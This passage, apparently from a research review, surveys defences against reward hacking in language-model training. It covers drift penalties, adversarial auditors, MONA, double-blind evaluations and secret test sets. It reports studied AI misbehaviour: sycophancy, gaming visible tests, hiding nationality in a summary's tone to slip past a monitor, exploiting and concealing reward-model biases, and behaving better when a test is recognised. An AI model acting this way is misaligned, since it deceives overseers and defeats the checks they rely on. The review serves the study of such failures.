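final odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((score of A − score of B) / λ).

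If A and B were equally likely at the start, how likely each becomes relative to the other depends only on the reward model's scores. With λ at 0.5, scoring one point higher makes A 7.4 times as likely as B, even if B is better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the AI changes but doesn't control the direction of the change.

The limit can fail when the reward model makes rare, extreme errors. Raising the probability of an output from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 to the divergence, compared with 1.6 for choosing the best of 12 candidates. If the reward model mistakenly gives that output a score of 10,000, the average score rises by 100. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes measuring drift with the Rényi divergence instead, which prevents this kind of unlimited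 inflation.

A drift limit can also hold back useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger drift penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it tied the model to its original mixture of good and bad answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that does not fix the faulty reward. It notes that some large training runs on reasoning tasks have succeeded without one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained the reward model itself to be cautious, then dropped the penalty without ill effect.

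How developers apply the limit also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) periodically moved the reference point to the current model. In theory this is equivalent to a weaker penalty, but it reached a significantly higher true reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a model close to its starting point in an early stage of training can make it exploit the reward more in a later stage.

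### Fresh labels

Developers can ask people to judge the outputs that a search finds. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual cycle. After each round of training, developers sample pairs of answers from the updated AI, have people compare them, and use the comparisons to train the next reward model. If the AI has learned to earn a high reward by using bullet points that readers dislike, raters will mark those answers down and the next reward model will score them lower.

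This works only for exploits that appear in the sample. If an exploit occurs in one answer in 1,000 and raters see 500 answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains it. Later training can still make the exploit common.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a reward model supplying the labels. Exploitation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after the third. Restarting the AI from its original version each round was the most robust approach, although it gave the AI less freedom to improve.

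### Training on known exploits

Bukharin and colleagues looked for exploits in advance by training an attacking AI to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. The attacks revealed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. People who compared the attacks with ordinary answers confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

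The researchers added about 1,000 of these attacks to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Training against the improved reward model could continue for two to three times as many steps before results deteriorated, but the whole process took three times as much computing. The method misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly.

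Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested several kinds of attack and found that protection against one often transferred poorly to others. Training on a combination of attacks worked best. Simple edits, such as swapping or deleting characters, could push a bad answer above a good one 93% of the time before this training and 63% after it. Replacing words with plausible alternatives still worked 97% of the time, although it took more edits. An AI judge preferred chatbots trained with the more robust reward models by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

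In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and added an auditor. They trained one AI to exploit the reward model and another, the auditor, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During the chatbot's training, an answer earned less reward the higher the auditor's estimate that it was an exploit. Among high-scoring answers, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

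The table shows their results for one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of solving a programming problem.

| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Drift limit | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
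| Ensemble, average score | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The ensemble averaged its scores, so the comparison doesn't show what pessimistic scoring would have achieved. The auditor also had the advantage of training on information about quality that the ratings alone didn't contain. Its examples of genuine answers were ones that people preferred and that had passed a check against the right answer or another objective measure.

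### When the reward model predicts raters correctly

Fixing errors in a reward model can expose overseers to more human error. Suppose an AI can give three answers to a question, and a reward model predicts the share of raters who will approve each one.

| Answer | Raters who approve | Prediction before repair | Prediction after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plainly explained | 70% | 70% | 70% |
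| Wrong, persuasively argued | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gibberish that triggers a flaw | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Before the repair, a search returns the gibberish, which nearly every rater rejects, so the developers know something is wrong. After the repair, it returns the persuasive wrong answer. Most raters approve that answer, and the developers may release the system. The repair is still worthwhile wherever raters like the correct answer best.

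None of the repairs reliably removes the persuasive wrong answer. Reward models trained on the same ratings will all give it a high score, so an ensemble won't lower that score, and an attacker that looks for disagreement won't find the answer. Fresh labels will confirm the high score. A drift limit will slow the AI's progress towards the wrong answer, but also towards any correct answer that it rarely gave at the start. A reward model that lasts for three times as many training steps also gives the AI more time to discover what raters get wrong.

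Experiments that use a large reward model in place of people can't test this. Beigi and colleagues come closest to testing it. They attribute the weaker results of Bukharin and colleagues' method on sycophancy to biases that the reward models share because they were trained on the same data. They also acknowledge that their own auditor may not correct failures caused by flaws in the ratings. Wen and colleagues' experiment provides similar evidence, since an AI trained with a reward model built from careful judgments still learned to win approval for wrong answers.

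### Better conditions for raters

If raters get more time, a developer can afford fewer ratings, but the loss may be small. If a developer gives raters 15 minutes per comparison instead of three, and so collects 60,000 comparisons instead of 300,000, the attainable gain falls by only about 7% under Aouad and colleagues' rule. A modest improvement in the ratings would more than make up for that. But time alone won't help raters who lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

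AI-written critiques can help raters catch mistakes they would otherwise miss, but can also persuade them to abandon correct judgments. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and raters approve 80 of those. If critiques expose half of the 80 but also persuade raters to reject 5% of the 800 correct answers, they prevent 40 mistakes and cause 40 new ones. This may partly explain why Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from simple aids. As in debate between AIs, a critic rewarded for convincing people may learn to raise false objections. Developers could instead plant known errors in answers and reward the critic only for finding them.

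Checks against ground truth address human error most directly, because they don't depend on what sounds right. They are expensive, so developers can usually check only a sample, and the penalty for failing a check must be large enough to offset the reward for mistakes that go unchecked. Suppose raters approve a persuasive wrong answer 80% of the time, approval earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and experts check 2% of answers. A model then scores higher on average by giving such answers than by declining, unless the penalty exceeds about 39 points. If experts check 20%, a penalty of just over three points is enough.

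The best available check on advice may be to see what happens when someone follows it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters a simulation of the consequences before they judge. A customer might like a chatbot's confident claim that a laptop has a certain feature, then rate the claim lower after the simulation shows the laptop arriving without that feature. The rater no longer has to guess how the advice will turn out, although the simulation can be wrong.

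### Training people to resist persuasion

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that a reward model would score higher. They also see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

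Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or promoted certain hotels. They knew the payments weren't real.

| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded, control group | Persuaded, after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no stated reason | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
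| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic lowered participants' odds of being persuaded by 42%, after adjusting for differences such as education and trust in AI. In the unadjusted figures, about a fifth fewer people were persuaded. The 42% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 4% to 65%, and the effect wasn't statistically significant in any single scenario. Participants met the chatbot soon after the tutorial, so the study doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

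The tutorial did not make people better at choosing which requests to refuse. The reduction was at least as large for the charity and the hotels as for the chatbot that had no good reason to ask for money. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance, which could make people reject good advice too.

The amounts people offered are more encouraging. Including people who gave nothing, the average donation was about $47 in the control group and $50 after LLMimic, while the average payment to the malicious chatbot fell from about $20 to $11. If this difference is real, LLMimic made people warier of the malicious chatbot without reducing donations. But only 22 people paid the malicious chatbot, and the money was imaginary, which makes it easier to give away.

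General resistance could make raters less accurate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They make 160 mistakes. If training lowered the odds of approval by 42% for every answer, they would approve 24 fewer wrong answers but reject 49 more correct ones, and their mistakes would rise to 185. That might be acceptable if approving a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. Fan and colleagues didn't test raters, who might respond differently from people deciding whether to donate.

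### Approval one step at a time

An AI that takes many actions can use early ones to influence how people judge later ones. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the training reward for doing this. Farquhar and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind, with Rohin Shah as senior author. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. With MONA, the reward for an action is

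immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action as a step towards the goal.

The overseer can look far ahead, but the AI gets no reward for what happens later. A complicated plan is therefore rewarded only if each step makes sense to the overseer beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a Gemini model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model was rewarded in the first step for writing correct tests, and in the second for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but it did better on hidden tests.

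In another task, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decision.

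MONA would remove much of the incentive for the strategy that Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish adversary learned in the trust game. Generous repayments in the first rounds cost money immediately and bring profit only later, so under MONA they would earn a reward only if an overseer approved of them. MONA would likewise give an AI adviser no reward for building a politician's trust in order to exploit it later. But if the politician already trusts the adviser and immediately approves of a false accusation, that approval still counts as a reward.

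Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy or any other manipulation that takes a single step. The AI still has an incentive to make its overseer believe an action will turn out well. Letting the AI explain its action before the overseer judges it may increase that risk. MONA also can't guarantee that an AI won't plan manipulation for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training.

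The benefit depends on keeping real consequences out of the approval. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signals returned. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' proposal to show raters the outcome, which helps them recognize bad advice but also rewards an AI for engineering outcomes that look good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge actions in advance and use other methods against single-step manipulation.

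MONA also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They developed it for much more capable ones, whose plans people might not be able to check.

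### Detecting steering

Overseers who can't prevent manipulation might still detect its effects on their behaviour. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a way to detect reward schedules that covertly steer people. It studies the same two kinds of task as Dezfouli and colleagues' first two games, choosing between two options and responding to some signals but not others.

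One method fits a small neural network, with four internal units, to a person's recorded choices. The network shows where the person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one option and winning nothing. An auditor calculates this resting point for each user and compares it with the range found in people whom nobody is steering. In the choice task, the adversary moved the resting point from −0.24 to +1.11, which reversed the direction of the preference.

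The method can flag steering without access to the system that controls the rewards, but it needs a long record of repeated choices and a reliable sample of normal behaviour. George and colleagues demonstrated it only on these two laboratory tasks. A rater who reads a different argument every few minutes doesn't produce such a record. A change in behaviour can also have innocent causes, such as one option really becoming better.

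People's resting points before any steering also predicted their susceptibility (correlation −0.60). 36% of participants resisted the adversary. A platform could use such predictions to protect its most susceptible users, but a manipulator with the same records could use them to choose targets.

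## Hiding the evaluator from the AI

Most of the defences so far still let an AI find an overseer's mistakes. Developers could instead try to keep the AI, or the people who use it, from learning enough about the overseer to predict those mistakes. They could keep four kinds of secret, each of which leaks in a different way.

| Secret | Overseers it could protect | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about people in general | Raters and reviewers | Almost everything people write or make reflects how they think |
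| The biases of particular raters | Raters | Ratings used in training reflect the biases |
| An evaluator model's weights or scores | Reviewers who use AI to judge papers or grant proposals | Applicants compare decisions |
| Test items | Raters who test a finished AI | Whoever runs the AI can see and keep the questions |

None of these secrets protects voters. The secret ballot hides how each person voted, but a campaign can still learn what persuades voters as a group by polling them, reading what they post, studying past elections and paying a sample of them to watch advertisements.

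### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considers hiding facts about people from an AI to keep it from becoming a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe instead of what is true. If the AI can't predict people's answers, answering honestly may become the easiest way to do well in training.

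Hiding the evaluator could work if the AI would otherwise become a simulator by reusing a model of people it had built for another purpose. With no information about people, it would have no such model to reuse. But Christiano thinks some information will inevitably leak, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. An honest AI might have no use for these clues, so training could favour a partly dishonest one that used them.

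An AI could also become a simulator by learning to translate its own picture of the world into a human one. Hiding information doesn't prevent this, because the answers people supply in training are enough to reveal how they see the world, and developers can't hide those answers from an AI they are training to produce them.

Christiano's broader concern is "security through obscurity". If a safety method depends on hiding a fixed set of facts, it becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at working them out. He strongly prefers methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He does have some hope of making training too complex for an AI to predict by involving other AI systems, which would improve as AI improved. He compares this to hiding a secret key, whereas hiding facts about people is more like hiding the details of a protocol.

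Raters' biases make a worse secret than a cryptographic key. Cryptographers assume that attackers know how a cipher works and keep only the key secret. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who guesses half the bits correctly gets no sign that those bits were right. Twenty yes-or-no biases allow only about a million combinations, and an AI that sees its scores doesn't have to try them all, because it can test the biases one at a time. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it, but a developer can't replace raters' biases once the AI has learned them.

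Christiano left open the option of hiding information. His specific arguments for why the problem is hard don't hold if information is hidden, and he said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

A comment on the essay considers how developers could make sure an AI stays ignorant about people. They could train a second model to extract facts about people from the AI's internal state, and penalize the AI whenever the second model succeeded. But if the second model already knew those facts, its success would not show that the AI knew them too. Developers could keep the second model too weak to learn the facts by itself, but then the AI might be able to hide them from it.

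The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes similar ideas from its early 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The proposals concern the reporter, the part of an AI that answers questions about what the rest of the AI represents.

One group of proposals would make the reporter useless for predicting people. A second model would use the reporter's internal activity to predict human behaviour, such as how uncertain a person would be, and the reporter would lose reward if the predictions were good. A reporter could get around this by simulating people in a scrambled form that the second model can't use. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, simulating in scrambled form could still be simpler, and training might favour it.

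Another proposal would compress the AI's internal state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed version would contain enough to answer questions, but not enough to reconstruct the camera footage and work out what a viewer would believe. However, the compressor itself could simulate a person, working out which situations that person would consider likely and encoding only those, mistakes included. This would take less space than an honest summary because it could leave out everything that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center still awarded prizes for the proposal because it wasn't clear that a compressor could do this in a reasonable time.

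Nobody has shown that real training would produce either counterexample. But the scrambled simulator suggests that failing to find a model of people in an AI is only weak evidence that the AI lacks one.

### What an AI does with its graders' flaws

Hiding raters' biases from an AI is useful only if the AI would otherwise use them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would do so by training it on fake articles, abstracts and memos that described 52 invented flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

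Reading the documents hardly changed how often the model exploited the flaws. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. The imitation data excluded any conversation where the other five could have come up. Afterwards, the model also exploited those five much more often, although its training had never rewarded that.

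The model also exploited flaws in reward models that it learned about only during a conversation. In one test, it received several news articles and a question about one of them, such as how a new solar panel works. Another article reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the formatting used to display programs. The model put its answer about solar panels in a code block.

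These results suggest that knowledge of an evaluator's flaws is dangerous when an AI has also learned to exploit such flaws in general. Removing the documents about the five untrained flaws would presumably have kept the AI from exploiting them, because training gave it no other way to learn about them. Removing the documents about the other 47 would have helped less, because training directly rewarded the AI for exploiting those flaws. Secrecy is therefore more promising for people who test a finished AI than for raters whose scores train it. It would also have to cover whatever the AI can read while it works, including published research on the flaws of reward models.

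The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. The flaws were fictional, the documents described them explicitly, and the researchers designed the training to make the model exploit them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using the same documents and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They replaced imitation and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Their model also exploited the five flaws it had not practised. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring replies did not, so the effect depends on the training method.

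The replication also shows why developers can't confirm that an AI doesn't know something by asking it. Before the researchers trained the model to conceal its aim, an automated interrogator could often get it to mention reward-model biases. After that training, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when it had been given the secret. In Marks and colleagues' original study, four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data discovered its aim, while the team that could only converse with it did not.

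### Tests that the developer can't see

Test questions are easier to hide from an AI than human nature is, but testing a company's private model usually exposes the questions. If evaluators send them to the company, they may end up in its training data, even by accident. The company could instead send the model to the evaluators, but it would risk leaking a very valuable secret.

Google DeepMind announced a way around this in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluators can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The test runs in a secure enclave, a set of processors that encrypt their own memory so that even the cloud company operating them can't read it.

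The enclave first produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on. The company then uploads its encrypted model, and the evaluators upload their encrypted questions. Each side must approve the other's code before it runs. Either side can black out trade secrets in its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

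Two organizations tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that is harmful in Singapore.

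AVERI's staff judged the model's answers in their test. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the tests. This protects the raters as well as the questions, because nobody can train a model of the raters' judgment on answers and verdicts they can't see.

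The pilot didn't fully achieve its intended secrecy. Rewriting all of Gemini's code to use openly available functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders can't rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to check it, because doing so requires private keys. The evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the fingerprint. The pilot therefore protects better against accidental leaks than against a company determined to cheat.

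Hiding the evaluator also doesn't hide the questions from the model during the test. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, as GPT-5.5 apparently did when Højmark and colleagues mentioned a conflict between its grader and its users.

The forum essay *Closed-Source Evaluations* proposes hiding the method of testing too. Trusted evaluators would buy new tools for inspecting AI systems, keep them secret, and tell companies only that a model failed, not why. A company that knew why could train the model until the tool no longer detected the problem, even though the problem might remain. One commenter doubted that evaluators have enough power over the leading companies to simply declare a failure, and thought this would require strict regulation.

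Even a test that reports only pass or fail helps a company that can keep submitting models. Suppose a secret test catches 90% of unsafe models, and a company submits 20 unsafe versions that differ enough for the test's mistakes to be independent. The chance that at least one passes is 88%. Evaluators would need to limit the number of attempts, or treat repeated failures as evidence against the version that finally passes.

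### Random tests

Hiding test items can also change what a developer tries to achieve. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a game between a developer who wants a high score and an evaluator who wants the AI to do well on every task that matters to society. The evaluator has tests for only some of these tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else.

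Suppose the evaluator instead picks one task at random from a private collection. The developer's best response is to maximize its AI's average performance over all the tasks it thinks might come up, including some the evaluator has never thought of. For example, a developer that doesn't know which languages a safety test will cover has a reason to make its AI safe in all of them. But this works only if the developer thinks a wide range of tasks might come up. Secrecy achieves nothing if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only in English.

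A single task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator will want to use more, but each task the developer sees reveals something about the collection. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting harm, measured as how far the AI falls short of the best one for society. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds and there are N possible tasks, the harm is at most a fixed maximum multiplied by

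kt / (kt + N).

The proof assumes that the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter. With 1,000 possible tasks and 12 monthly rounds, revealing 10 tasks a month gives a limit of 11% of the maximum, and revealing 100 gives 55%. But using fewer tasks makes the scores less reliable. If a model's scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average score has a standard error of 9.5 points with 10 tasks and 3 points with 100.

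The evaluator can recover by finding out what its tests miss, for instance from reports of failures in real use, and adding tests that cover it. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind isn't enough, because the developer can still learn which kinds to expect. The researchers simulated this with 400 tasks based on an existing benchmark. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator initially knew of only four. The harm grew from round to round when the evaluator never corrected its selection, but rose for a while and then declined when it did.

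The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the selection, as many public benchmarks do. The theory applies to a developer choosing what to train for, and is of little help in understanding either an AI that recognizes a test or a rater who makes predictable mistakes.

### What an evaluator's scores give away

An evaluator that keeps its rules secret still has to publish its decisions, and people can use those decisions to infer the rules. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit scores to work out the credit agency SCHUFA's secret formula.

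A group can learn much more about a secret AI reviewer than one applicant can. Suppose that rewriting a paper raises the reviewer's score by 0.45 points, the average gain Baumann and colleagues found, and that scores otherwise have a standard deviation of one point. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 80 rewritten papers and 80 ordinary ones. A company that edits papers for many authors could run that test, but a single author couldn't. Secrecy therefore gives an advantage to applicants with money or connections.

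A weakness found in one evaluator may also exist in another. Some of Li and colleagues' rewritten abstracts still raised scores when the reviewing model changed, so hiding the choice of model only partly protects a conference. Choosing an unusual model would probably protect it more.

Secrecy protects raters less when other people make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues' programs misled evaluators whose judgments were not used in training, so hiding those evaluators' individual biases would have made no difference.

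### When hiding the rule hurts the evaluator

Secrecy can also make an evaluator less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change how they present themselves to get a favourable decision, such as borrowers who open extra credit cards to look more reliable. It defines the price of opacity as the evaluator's error rate when applicants have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

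Suppose people with credit scores of 60 or more repay their loans, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more reliable. A bank that expects this sets its threshold at 70. If applicants know the threshold, everyone between 60 and 70 raises their score to 70 and gets a loan. People below 60 can't reach 70, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants guess that it is 68. Reliable borrowers with scores from 60 to 68 raise them only to 68, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank rejects both groups. If 15% of applicants have scores between 60 and 70, the bank's error rate rises from zero to 15%, although the guess was only two points too low. A guess of 72 causes fewer errors, because only people between 60 and 62 wrongly conclude that they can't qualify.

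Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which hiding the rule must increase the evaluator's errors. It concerns the applicants who would get a different decision if they had to guess the rule than if they knew it. Secrecy increases errors if these applicants' share of the population is more than twice the rule's error rate when everyone knows it. All of them would be accepted if they knew the rule and rejected if they guessed. Rejecting them corrects a mistake only if they are unqualified, and the unqualified ones can't outnumber the mistakes the known rule makes. If the group is more than twice that size, most of its members must be qualified, so secrecy causes more errors than it corrects.

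In tests on 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Qualified applicants with few contacts, and therefore few examples to learn from, were more likely to be turned down.

The evaluator in this model has already made its rule stricter because it expects gaming, so honest applicants also have to adjust to pass. It also can't predict how applicants will misjudge the rule, so it can't allow for their mistakes. Hiding the rule still reduced errors in some of the experiments.

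A grant agency could meet these conditions if its AI reviewer marked down every proposal to allow for exaggeration. Applicants who didn't know this and described their work modestly would lose to those who had guessed it. Raters are less likely to meet the conditions, because a correct and clear answer usually wins their approval without any adjustment. But an AI in training has to learn from raters what people want, so developers who hide the raters' biases can't also hide their standards.

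Revealing part of a rule can work better than revealing all of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) considers applicants who have a rough idea of the rule and an evaluator who can truthfully narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a job is worth one unit to an unqualified applicant, and faking a credential costs 0.75. If applicants know which credential decides the outcome, faking it gains them 0.25. If they know only that it is one of two, each equally likely, faking one brings an expected benefit of 0.5, which is less than the cost.

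Qualified applicants may still need guidance, and an employer can tell them which topics an interview will cover without revealing the questions. Cohen and colleagues show that finding the best amount to reveal is computationally hard in general, though they solve some simple cases. The evaluator also has to know roughly what applicants already believe, which is difficult when the applicant is an AI.

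### Secrecy and outside checks

If outsiders can't examine an evaluator, they can't discover that it is biased or wrong. But publishing an AI reviewer's model and prompt, as Baumann and colleagues recommend, also shows authors what to target.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that agencies using AI to help assess grant proposals run the AI reviewer in a secure enclave, which would produce a signed record for each proposal. The record would link the submitted file, the cleaned-up text that the AI read, the model and scoring rules, and the result. Applicants would see neither the model nor the rules, but an auditor could confirm that the agency had used the approved versions and hadn't altered the result.

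The record would not show that the rules were fair or the assessment correct. Someone with access to the model would have to check that separately, and Bicakci leaves the final decision to a human panel. The design also would not stop applicants from learning about the rules by comparing their results.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the way of combining scores. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, already works roughly like this. Its current questions are secret, but its publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

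A private test for AI needs more protection than an exam for people, because a company that receives the test through its online service can store all of it, while a student can remember and pass on only a few questions. Partial secrecy may not be enough. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions from its users, but its scoring method is public and fixed, so developers can still optimize for what its voters like.

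Publishing the design doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that its clients' training data may resemble its tests, which would give those clients an advantage that outsiders couldn't detect without seeing the questions.

Evaluators also need privacy from the companies they assess. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, the public can't fully trust evaluators' independence or results. This is a reason to hide questions from a developer, but not from everyone. A second evaluator with no ties to the first could inspect the questions under the same confidentiality rules, though this would add one more place from which they could leak.
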